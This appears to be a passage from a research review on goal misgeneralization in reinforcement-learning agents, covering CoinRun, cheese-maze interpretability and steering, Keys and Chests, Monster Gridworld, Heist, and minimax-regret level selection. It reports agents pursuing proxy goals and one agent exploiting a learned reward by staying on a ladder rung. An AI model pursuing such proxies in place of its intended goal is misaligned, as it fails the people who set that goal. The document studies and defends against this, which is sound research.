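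Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun to measure generalization and described its goal as collecting the coin. They thought hard about varying the levels, but the coin stayed at the end of every level, which unintentionally made the goal ambiguous.

The missing information can be as little as one person's choice between two goals, once an algorithm has proposed them. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without any reward, and used their company's own algorithm to produce two candidate goals, which amounted to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by picking one of two pictures. After training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of both goals, with no human choice, and 59.13% for the standard agent. Some of the gain over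 the standard agent may come from the extra practice on levels with moved coins.

### The missing test of network size

No published study seems to have varied network size on the moved-coin test. Koch and colleagues used the same architecture throughout. The nearest result is in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which found that networks with more parameters than they needed generalised better on CoinRun. But the coin was in its usual place, so an agent that got better at running right would have produced the same result.

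Shah and colleagues used a network with 64, 128 and 128 channels in its three blocks, four times the standard IMPALA numbers. It also had a memory and about a thousand times as many training levels as the original agent, but with the coin fixed at the end it failed in the same way. The training algorithm also differed, so this comparison between studies isn't a controlled test of size, but it makes it unlikely that the original failure came from a network that was too small.

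Koch and colleagues suggested that size could help when the real goal is hard to predict, because a larger network may model the goal better and so rely less on a proxy. This probably doesn't apply to CoinRun, where the coin is a plain yellow object that even fairly small networks can detect.

With the coin always at the end, a larger network could change only which of two equally successful rules the agent learned. Size might matter more if the coin were moved in a few training levels. A larger network might learn the correct rule from fewer of these levels, as larger networks did with ordinary levels, or it might memorise the exceptions and keep running to the right in all other levels. Training one of the original agents took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so the experiment would take little compute.

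## Inside a maze-solving network with two goals

The cheese mazes show what an added second rule can look like. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network trained by Langosco and colleagues, which had 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right corner, and the agent learned to reach it in nearly every episode. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in the maze, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes, went to the corner in others, and occasionally stopped somewhere else.

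The training levels penalised pure corner-seeking. The cheese was usually a few squares from the corner, so an agent that went to the corner and stayed there would often have missed it. But the agent always started at the bottom left, and heading for the corner always brought it close to the cheese. The rule "head for the corner, and take the cheese once it is near" would have worked on every training level. Under that rule, the corner is a means of finding cheese, and heading there stops being useful once the cheese is somewhere else.

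### Which mazes send the agent to the cheese

The agent has to choose at the *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The mazes have no loops, so each has at most one decision square. Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then discarded those with no decision square or with cheese in the training region. In the remaining 5,239, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A useful prediction therefore has to be more accurate than guessing "cheese" for every maze, which would be right equally often.

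They used logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of reaching the cheese from a weighted sum of the maze's features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃

A negative weight b means the agent is less likely to reach the cheese when feature x is larger. The method also penalised large weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. The researchers fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this with ten random splits. Of eleven candidate features, six beat the 71.4% baseline when used alone. The researchers kept the three whose weights had the most stable signs.

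| Feature | Weight | Accuracy without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

With all three, the predictions were right 82.4% of the time, making a little over a third fewer errors than the baseline. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the agent draws each action at random according to the probabilities its network produces.

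The cheese's distance from the corner matters most, which a simple account of the agent's goals would not predict. Suppose the agent gave the cheese a fixed value C and the corner a fixed value K, and discounted both by a factor γ for each step needed to reach them. With the cheese c steps away and the corner k steps away, it would choose the cheese whenever γ^c × C is greater than γ^k × K. Its choice would then depend on the numbers of steps, not on straight-line distances.

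An earlier blog post by Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes behavior in two mazes that conflicts with this account. The agent went four squares out of its way for the cheese in one maze, but did not go two squares out of its way in the other, where the cheese was farther from the corner.

### Could the distance effects be artefacts?

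A reader of the blog post warned that when features are correlated, their regression weights can be misleading and can even have the wrong sign. The features here are strongly correlated (0.886 between two of the distances). The post's regression had oddly shown that the agent was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. Another reader found this natural, since a distant corner takes more effort to reach, but the researchers came to regard it as an artefact.

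In reply, they refitted the regression on thousands of random splits and on 200 random subsets of the features, and reported that the three main features kept their signs in all or nearly all cases. Two of their other findings don't depend on the regression. When they moved walls to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the agent became far less likely to pursue it. The agent also succeeded every time the cheese was inside the training region, and less often as the cheese moved away from it.

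The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square is much less certain. Mini and colleagues conclude from it that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit, separately from the number of steps. But their table for a regression on six features gives this distance a positive weight, +0.523. This may be a misprint, since they state that the sign never changed. In a second batch of mazes, including the distance didn't improve some of the regressions at all. Across thirteen networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, its weight was zero for three and positive for one.

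### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the screen. The researchers moved the cheese and found eleven channels whose positive values moved with it.

To check what information these channels carry, the researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the eleven channels' values with those from another. The swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the cheese's position, though apparently not only through that. The contrast was weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Action probabilities changed by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and by 1.26% with the second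 maze chosen at random. This average may hide large changes at the few squares where the agent has a real choice.

The researchers then set a single number in one of these channels, channel 55, to +5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 numbers unchanged. They had tuned this value by hand on one maze. The agent often went to the part of the maze that matched the edited number's position and ignored the real cheese.

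To measure how well this worked, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the t actions on the shortest path to the target:

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × π_t)^(1/t)

P is a score per step, not the probability of reaching the target. If P is 0.9 on a path of 20 steps, the agent has about a 12% chance of walking straight there (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). In 13×13 mazes with no cheese, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647 over all target squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. Real cheese on the target square attracted the agent more strongly than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

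The edits worked best near the path from the start to the top-right corner. P was about 0.9 for targets on that path but below 0.3 for targets 25 steps from it. The unedited agent also tends to stay near that path, which explains part of the drop, but the edits raised P at every distance. With channel values swapped in from other mazes, the agent likewise went to apparent cheese near the corner and tended to ignore apparent cheese far from it.

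The eleven channels detect cheese wherever it is, so the way later layers use these channels probably makes the cheese's influence depend on its position.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) looks at the last convolutional layer of the same network, where some channels amount to instructions such as "go up" or "go right". The author selected cases where the agent was at a decision square and the "go right" channel was strongly active. With cheese in the training region, the cheese was to the right in 98% of these cases. With cheese elsewhere, it was to the right in only 33%, and in the rest, the corner was to the right. The agent went right in 98% of cases in both settings. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when it is in the training region.

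With the "go up" channel switched off, the agent found the cheese in 52% of 1,000 mazes where it was in the bottom right-hand corner, up from 40%. This channel therefore causes some of the failures.

### A belief about the cheese or a wish for it?

The blog post described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". One reader objected that the channel might only encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Changing that belief would redirect the agent without changing its goal, just as someone who misremembers where their keys are would look in the wrong drawer but still want the keys.

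Turner replied that by "motivation" he meant the whole chain of computation that draws the agent towards a target, including the part that locates the target. He added that any motivation will look like mere mechanism once someone has traced it far enough. Another reply was that the cheese channels seem to start different computations, each of which encourages the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The reader answered that editing beliefs would not reliably control a smarter agent with more complicated plans, and Turner agreed.

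The belief reading fits the other experiments better. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference from its activity as the agent moved around. In most cases the agent then behaved as if they had hidden the cheese. Adding the difference instead did not make the agent seek cheese more. That makes sense if the difference encodes "there is cheese here", since the agent could already see the cheese. The subtraction also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

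The corner seems to attract the agent separately from the cheese. In *Maze-solving agents* (2023), Turner compared the network's activity in a normal maze with its activity in the same maze with an extra corridor to the extreme top right. Adding this difference to the network's activity in other mazes drew the agent to the corner. When he also subtracted the cheese difference, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so the two influences are at least partly separable. But subtracting the corner difference did not weaken the corner's attraction, and Turner couldn't explain why.

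### Shard theory and the wrong context

The maze project grew out of shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope as an account of human values. The theory treats values as influences on decisions, formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). For example, if seeing a friend smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend.

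Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, extends this to artificial agents and calls each such influence a shard. He predicts that simple agents will acquire many proxies for reward at once, rather than end up with a single one, because training strengthens whatever helped produce reward. He also thought the theory would probably turn out to be wrong.

The maze network fits this picture fairly well. It has at least two influences, and the cheese affects the agent more when it is near the place where the agent used to find it. However, Turner proposed only one behavioural test before the project began, which was whether straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters after accounting for the number of steps. That effect turned out to be the least secure of the three.

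In the discussion of the blog post, Turner also argued that the network is evidence against a common view of training, in which training selects the rules that earn the most reward and the network's biases only decide between rules that earn equal reward. Going to the corner did not earn the most reward in training, yet the network kept a tendency to do it. Another reader doubted that anyone holds so strict a view, since it implies that training would nearly always produce networks that memorise the training levels. The argument also seems incomplete, because heading for the corner and then taking nearby cheese did earn full reward, and training could have selected that rule for this reason.

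This network learned to make the cheese's influence depend on context, but on the wrong context. The designers wanted the agent to seek cheese everywhere, but the cheese has less influence when it is far from the corner, and the agent often goes to the corner when there is no cheese there. An agent could make a similar mistake with keys by valuing them based on whether a maze looks like its training mazes, rather than on how many chests are left. These experiments examined only the agent's choices of action, so the critic may have valued the cheese and the corner differently.

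### More places for the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained several networks, varying the size of the region where the cheese could appear. The agent that had only seen cheese in the corner square ignored it elsewhere, and Turner found that the 2×2 agent rarely went out of its way for it. Agents trained with regions of 3×3 or larger also pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 block. So the cheese's position had to vary a little in training before the cheese affected the agent's choices.

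More variety did not remove the corner's influence. In Mini and colleagues' regressions, the weight on the cheese's distance from the corner was negative for all thirteen networks, from 3×3 (−1.935) to 15×15 (−1.726), with no clear trend in between. Each regression used only about 550 mazes, and the weights measure how the chance of success changes with distance, not how often the agent fails. Failures did become rarer as the region grew, as Langosco and colleagues found.

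These networks all had the same architecture, so comparing them can't show whether size matters. The 5×5 network made almost no errors in training, so, as in CoinRun, a larger network could do little more than change which successful rule the agent learned.

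## Keys and shields: objects worth having only as a means

The cheese in those mazes gave reward directly. Two other experiments used objects, a key and a shield, that gave no reward themselves and helped the agent get reward only under certain conditions. In both experiments, agents kept collecting the object when it no longer helped.

### More keys than chests

Koch and colleagues adapted Heist into a game called Keys and Chests, following a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The agent picks up any key it walks over, and the key appears in an inventory in the top right corner of the screen. If the agent reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest, uses up one key, and receives a reward. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests.

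On the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it headed for the keys in the inventory display and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them while at least one chest was still closed. The researchers describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible, "while sometimes visiting chests".

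In CoinRun, running to the right earned full reward in training, but collecting keys alone doesn't, because the agent also has to reach chests. The training levels had a chest for every key (for example, 3 keys and 10 chests), so the only thing they didn't determine was what the agent should do with a surplus key.

The published evidence is mostly a description of recorded episodes, plus a graph showing that average return was much lower on the test levels than on the training levels. If the researchers simply swapped the numbers of keys and chests, the maximum return was the same on both, because each reward takes one key and one chest. An agent that collected every key before opening the chests would still earn that maximum, only later. The low return therefore suggests that the agent often left chests closed, either because it ran out of time or because it got stuck trying to reach the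 display.

In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, Shimi suggested instead that the agent might have learned to collect all the keys and then open all the chests. This would have reduced its discounted return only slightly in training, where the discount factor was 0.999 and a delay of 70 steps lowered the value of a reward by only 7%. The low return on the test levels is evidence against this explanation, unless the agent usually ran out of time before it could finish.

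We don't know whether the critic also overvalued the surplus keys, because Langosco and colleagues examined value estimates only in CoinRun.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

Shah and colleagues studied a similar case in a game they call Monster Gridworld. The agent moves on a 14×14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It receives a reward of 1 for each apple and −1 for colliding with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The monsters chase the agent and are faster than it is because they sometimes move twice in a turn. Shields are therefore useful only while monsters remain.

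The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on episodes of 200 steps. They did ten training runs for each length, discarded the best and the worst, and tested each of the other eight on 100 episodes.

Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so agents trained on 25-step episodes had rarely seen a grid without them. In longer test episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. But they did not ignore apples, and Shah and colleagues place their goal somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only while monsters remain.

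Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem. The 100-step agents behaved almost identically to the 200-step agents, and once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moved at random.

Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, or at least 120 million episodes for an agent with 25-step episodes. An agent with 200-step episodes played an eighth as many in the same number of steps, but its episodes lasted long enough to include grids without monsters. The longer episodes also changed how far ahead the agent had to plan, so starting some 25-step episodes without monsters would show whether the empty grids alone were enough.

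The 25-step agents could have learned from the fact that, as Shah and colleagues point out, they earned reward for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in training, so there was little pressure to correct the preference.

All three groups used the same small image-processing network, with two convolutional stages of 16 channels each. It learned to pursue shields only in the right situations when the training data included both kinds of situation, so a lack of capacity can't explain why the 25-step agents failed.

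### Why the agents kept collecting

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent in Keys and Chests learned to pursue keys partly because collecting keys is a less sparse goal than opening chests. Each chest takes a key to open, so the agent does collect keys at least as often as it opens chests. But chests were plentiful in training, so nearly every key should soon have opened one, and the difference in frequency was probably small.

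The scarcity of keys may matter more. Suppose a beginner needs one key and one chest to earn a reward of 1, after which the game ends. If keys are scarce, it might reach a key half the time and then reach a chest 90% of the time. If chests are scarce, these chances are reversed. The table gives the training signal A = r + γV(s′) − V(s) for each successful step, assuming γ = 1 and accurate value estimates.

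| | Keys scarce | Chests scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Value before taking the key | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Value while holding the key | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Training signal for taking the key | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Training signal for opening the chest | 0.10 | 0.50 |

When keys are scarce, training mainly reinforces fetching keys, even though the reward comes from the chest. This is because the agent's expected reward rises most at the step that was least certain to succeed. So an actor could learn a strong tendency to fetch keys even from a critic whose value estimates are all correct on the training levels.

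These two explanations predict different behavior from an agent trained with plenty of keys. If the agent pursues surplus keys because they are a denser signal than chests, it should pursue them at least as much, since the keys would be denser still. If it pursues them because keys were scarce in training, the tendency should weaken. A later gridworld version of the task, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, includes levels where keys are scarce and levels where they are plentiful.

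The correct rule may also be hard to compute, because the agent has to compare the number of keys it holds with the number of chests left. But the training levels gave the network no reason to make that comparison. Evidence that counting is the problem would have to come from agents trained on levels with surplus keys, if small networks still failed and larger ones succeeded. The shield results make this explanation less necessary, because noticing whether there is a monster on the grid is much easier than comparing two counts, and agents failed at that too when their training data rarely required it.

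In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, a small network did learn to act on a count. An agent earned a reward of 1 for every tree it chopped on a grid with up to ten trees, and new trees grew more slowly when fewer were left. The agent never started a new episode, so the effects of its chopping carried forward. At first it chopped almost everything down and then earned next to nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when there were six or fewer and to chop when there were seven or more. This network also had just two stages of 16 channels. The task was easier than Keys and Chests, since the input marked each tree exactly and the agent needed only one count. Still, after a long period of low reward from chopping too much, the agent came to value chopping differently depending on how many trees were left.

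The agents may also have picked up objects they didn't need just by wandering, since a discount factor of 0.999 barely penalizes longer paths. In Monster Gridworld, the comparison with random movement helps to rule this out. The 100-step and 200-step agents picked up useless shields about as often as a random agent, as expected if they simply ran into them. The 25-step agents collected more than that, so they were pursuing them.

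Keys and Chests has no such comparison. The reported detours suggest that the agent was not just careless, since a careless agent should pick up keys near its path and leave distant ones. It would help to count how often the agent went out of its way for a surplus key, and how often it did the same for a new object that does nothing. It would also help to compare the agent with two hand-written programs, one that collects keys as fast as possible and one that opens chests as fast as possible.

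None of these explanations accounts for the agent's attempts to reach the inventory display. The agent already has the keys shown there, and no route leads to them. The simplest explanation is that part of the network responds to the appearance of a key anywhere on the screen, as a context-free feature would. Keys seldom piled up in the display during training, because a chest was usually nearby, so the agent had little chance to learn that a row of keys in the corner is not worth approaching. This is partly a failure of perception, and it wouldn't necessarily occur in a game that showed the inventory as a number.

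### A Heist agent that changes its target

In the original Heist game, keys are also only a means, because the agent scores only by stealing the gem, according to *EnvGen* (2024). To reach the gem, the agent opens a blue, a green and a red lock, in that order. Some levels have fewer locks or none.

The blog post *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines an agent trained on this game. Its network had 5 convolutional layers instead of IMPALA's usual 15, which made it easier to analyse. The small network could not learn to play well from the usual fixed set of 200 to 500 levels, although the full IMPALA network can learn from a limited set. With unlimited levels and about 800 million training steps, the small network reached an average reward of 9.99 out of 10.

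The maze network had channels that tracked the cheese, so the author looked for channels that tracked each key. The author repeated the same walk through a T-shaped maze with a different object at the end each time. The same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, but at different strengths. Their activity over time was also very similar across objects, with average correlations of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

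The post then follows these signals through whole episodes. Places the agent still had to visit produced strongly negative signals. When the agent collected an object, the signals around that object jumped to nearly zero. In one channel, the average over the whole screen rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. The post calls this *spatial gating*, because the signal in each part of the maze determines whether the agent will go there.

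To test whether these signals affect the agent's choices, the author set them to zero in three arms of a cross-shaped maze. All the paths stayed open, but the agent always went to the fourth arm. It avoided the zeroed areas whichever object they contained, and zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. A strongly negative signal therefore seems to mark a place as unfinished. The post also suggests that negative signals suppress future targets, but that fits the result less well, because removing the suppression should make the agent more likely to enter the zeroed arms.

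The network seems to use the overall level of its signals to gauge how far the agent has got. With no changes, the agent in the cross-shaped maze took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every signal in the fourth layer, which made the signals more like those from later in the game, made it take the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key 52% of the time, which the author can't fully explain.

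This network changes how it treats an object as the situation changes, probably because it was trained on Heist, where the right target changes several times within a level. An agent that kept returning to where the blue key had been would never reach the gem, nor would one that headed straight for the gem while a lock was in the way. Every level with locks therefore penalised the agent for ignoring what it had already done. In Keys and Chests, by contrast, the agent could go after every key it saw without losing anything.

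But the cross-shaped maze had no locks. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, the only object that earned a reward, and it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. Its training levels had included mazes without keys or locks, where it went directly to the gem. If a key always came with a lock that it opened, the agent could learn the order of the targets without learning that keys are useful only for opening locks.

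The agent's tendency to pursue keys was also hard to override. Shifting the signals in the network's first layer made the agent choose the gem at most 50% of the time, compared with at most 12% for the second layer and at most 3% for the fourth. The author suggests that changes to the first layer work better because they come before the network has combined its information about the possible targets.

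The post cautions that these results come from one game and one small network, mostly at a single point in its training, and that a full-size IMPALA network might solve the task differently. Adding a constant to a whole layer also produces signals that the network doesn't normally generate, so the agent may not be choosing its target in the usual way. Setting signals to zero is better evidence because zero is within their normal range. The study shows that a small network can learn this kind of gating, but it didn't compare networks of different sizes, so it can't show whether a larger one would be more likely to take account of the locks.

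### When the reward function includes the means

In all of these games the reward function was correct. Keys and shields never earned anything, and whatever went wrong was in what the agent learned. Marklund and colleagues study a different problem, in which the reward function itself treats a means as an end. They define the degree of confusion β by

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V*

where r is the true reward, V* is the true value under the best policy, and r̂ is the faulty reward function that the agent maximises. The constants c and k allow for a change of scale or a constant shift, neither of which affects which policy is best. If β is 0, the reward function is correct. If β is 1, the agent receives the whole value of a situation as reward each time it is there.

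In the earlier example, where the end gives a reward of 100 after an average wait of 100 steps, a very small β is enough to make the wrong policy optimal. Relative to the waiting state, the means has a true value of about 97 and the end about 99. Mixing in a share β of value changes the reward for the means from −1 to about −1 + 98β. An agent that stays at the means gets this reward at every step, while one that keeps going round averages about 0.97 + 0.95β per step. The two are equal when β is about 0.02. The best policy is still to go round when β is 0.01, but at 0.03 it is to stay at the means forever, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

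Engineers can introduce much more confusion than this when they infer a reward function from people's choices. Suppose people compare two short recordings of an agent and prefer the one that leaves it better placed for the future. A common algorithm assumes they are judging only the reward within each recording. Marklund and colleagues prove that this algorithm learns the value function plus a constant if people compare single steps from the same starting point and there is enough data. This corresponds to a β of 1. With longer recordings, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

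The same information about the future can be harmless in a different form. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues on rewarding an agent with the *advantage* of each action, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available, expressed as a negative number. The best action then earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent gains nothing by lingering at a means. This holds for exact advantages, but Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly with learned approximations.

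Marklund and colleagues argue that an environment is sensitive to this confusion when the agent can't return often to states with high reward but can return often to states that have high value and little reward of their own. They give an example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on the game with a reward function learned from human feedback. The function rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, so it stayed on the top rung indefinitely and never finished the level.

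Keys and Chests has the first property because each chest opens only once, but it mostly lacks the second because surplus keys run out. The exception is the keys in the inventory display, which stay on the screen however long the agent pursues them. Even with a correct reward function, the agent could spend the rest of an episode trying to reach them.

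## How many distinguishing levels are enough

The original key-collecting agent never trained on a level where keys outnumbered chests. A few such levels might have corrected the agent, or they might have been too rare to change what it learned. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study how rare distinguishing levels can be before they stop correcting an agent, using two theorems and experiments that include a new version of the key game.

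The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in the levels the agent meets afterwards. The risk of goal misgeneralization is greatest when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

They also use *regret*, which measures how far a policy (a rule for choosing actions) falls short on a level:

regret = best return any policy could get on the level − return this policy gets

Suppose the best policy would earn 0.95 on a level by walking to the cheese, and the agent earns nothing because it waits in an empty corner. The agent's regret is 0.95. If walls cut the cheese off completely, every policy earns nothing, so the regret is zero.

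### Nearly optimal on average, or on every level

Training rarely finds the best policy, so both theorems include a tolerance, ε. A policy counts as nearly optimal if its result is within ε of the best possible result.

The first theorem concerns the usual aim of training, the highest average return over the training levels. Returns run from 0 to 1, and on each distinguishing level some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal loses more than an amount C. If α is at most ε, some nearly optimal policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly and, after training, falls short of the best average return by more than β × C.

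For example, suppose α is 1% and ε is 2%. A policy that always goes to the corner is optimal on 99% of the training levels. Even if it earns nothing on the rest, its average is at most 0.01 below the best, which is within the tolerance of 0.02. If 90% of later levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.5 on each of those, its average across all later levels is more than 0.45 below the best.

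This shows that training *could* settle on the proxy, not that it will, because the theorem leaves out the biases of the network and the training method. Training could also settle on the proxy when α exceeds ε. The proof covers the worst case, in which a proxy-seeking policy loses everything on distinguishing levels, but a policy that loses only 0.2 on each would stay within the same 2% tolerance even if those levels made up 10% of training. Surplus keys may well be such a case, since an agent that fetches them and still opens every chest loses only some time.

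The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. The aim is *minimax regret*, which means minimizing the policy's regret on the levels where it is largest. Any policy within ε of the best on this measure is also within ε of the best return on every mixture of levels from the space considered.

An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, and on average over any mixture of levels. With a 2% tolerance, this excludes a policy that waits in an empty corner, however rarely training would have produced the level where that policy fails.

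A 2% tolerance on average allows complete failure on one level in fifty, so the same tolerance in the worst case is much harder to meet. The second theorem therefore shifts the difficulty from having enough of the right levels to finding a policy that does well on all of them. If the search for the worst levels is imperfect, the guarantee weakens by the amount of the shortfall. It can also weaken if the agent can't see everything. When two levels look identical but the reward is on the left in one and on the right in the other, no policy can avoid regret on both, and reducing regret on other levels below that unavoidable amount doesn't improve the objective.

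Network size appears in neither theorem, but it could affect ε. If a larger network gets closer to the best average return, a smaller share of distinguishing levels should be enough to rule out the proxy. If the share is zero, the proxy remains optimal however small ε becomes.

### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three games, each set in a 13×13 maze. They trained agents with PPO and a network based on IMPALA. In ordinary training, they drew each new level at random from a fixed mixture. They used values of α between 0.00001 and 0.1, along with 0 and 1 for comparison. They tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

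| Game | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

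Below these shares, the agents still played ordinary levels well but pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing ones. In Keys and Chests, the agents that scored worse also tended to carry more keys, so their low scores came mainly from pursuing the wrong goal rather than a lack of skill.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels had been enough, but no one had tried smaller shares. The new results show that a small share of distinguishing levels can fail completely, and that the share an agent needs varies from game to game.

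Thousands of distinguishing levels were too few in both games. An agent in Cheese in the Corner saw roughly 1.6 million levels, since 256 copies of the game ran in parallel and each of about 6,100 updates used a new batch of levels. When 1% of those levels, or about 16,000, were distinguishing, the agent still learned to go to the corner. In Keys and Chests, where training lasted twice as long, about 31,000 levels with surplus keys were not enough.

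The share of distinguishing levels needed also depends on how readily the network picks up the proxy. Cheese on a Dish deliberately gave the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's. When the network got one copy of each, random sampling worked fairly well even with very few distinguishing levels. The extra copies made random sampling much more likely to fail, although the levels were the same. It would therefore be hard to work out a safe share for a new task from its levels alone.

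The researchers used one network design throughout, so these thresholds say nothing about how a larger or smaller network would do.

### Choosing levels by regret

When distinguishing levels are rare, a training program can raise their share by choosing levels where the agent has high regret. The researchers tried two such methods.

*Prioritized level replay* (PLR) keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the generator, measures the agent's regret on them without training, and keeps those with the highest regret. In other rounds the agent trains on levels from the buffer. *ACCEL* does the same but also edits the levels the agent has just trained on, for example by adding a wall or moving the starting point, and keeps the edited levels if their regret is high. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes this as exploring the neighbourhood of high-regret levels. In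 the main experiments, no edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL's edits could produce more distinguishing levels only from those it had already found.

An agent that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. The few levels with cheese elsewhere therefore stay in the buffer while ordinary ones drop out, and the agent trains on the levels it fails until it stops failing them. This doesn't require anyone to know the proxy goal or label the levels that expose it.

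Choosing the levels where the agent scores lowest would not work, because many of them may be impossible. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), regret is low on levels that are too easy or impossible, and highest on levels that are hard but solvable. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues chose levels by low score in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the buffer was unsolvable for most values of α, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents didn't learn to play even ordinary levels well.

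Choosing training levels by regret helped a great deal. In Cheese in the Corner, every version worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels that the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000. Maps of where the agents succeeded showed that some still had "blind spots", cheese positions that they failed to reach. A policy that nearly minimized its worst-case regret would have no serious blind spots, so training had not found such a policy.

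These methods could not increase the share of distinguishing levels when there were none to start with. The researchers then allowed edits that could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. With those edits, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralization even when α was zero. But whoever wrote the edits had already decided that the cheese's position and the ratio of keys to chests could vary.

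### Why the estimate failed with surplus keys

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return. In the cheese games, the researchers calculated this return from the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, they compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. This is rarely possible in larger tasks, so the researchers also tested a method that estimated regret as the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level minus its current average there.

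With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that an agent on a level with ten keys and three chests always spends so long on keys that it opens only one chest. Its true regret is 2, but it has never opened more than one chest, so its estimated regret is 0. On a level with three keys and ten chests, it opens 2.5 chests on average and has once opened 3, so its estimated regret is 0.5. ACCEL therefore keeps this ordinary level and discards the one with ten keys, which would have corrected the agent.

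The researchers give a similar explanation. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom gets a high return there by chance. They think ACCEL's flexibility made the problem worse, presumably because it let ACCEL fill the buffer with edited copies of the wrong levels. The failure occurred in the only game of the three that involves instrumental value, and it may be typical of such cases, because an agent that puts the means before the end may never get the return that would reveal its mistake.

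Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out the same weakness in a common estimate of this type, which needs at least one successful attempt at a level. They instead use the agent's own value function, or critic. When the critic predicted a high return and the agent then did worse, they count the difference as regret. They report that this consistently improved training. However, it might not help with a misgeneralized goal, because the critic's values may contain the same error. The CoinRun critic gave the coin no discernible value when it was away from the wall, so its predictions would probably show no loss when the agent ran past the coin.

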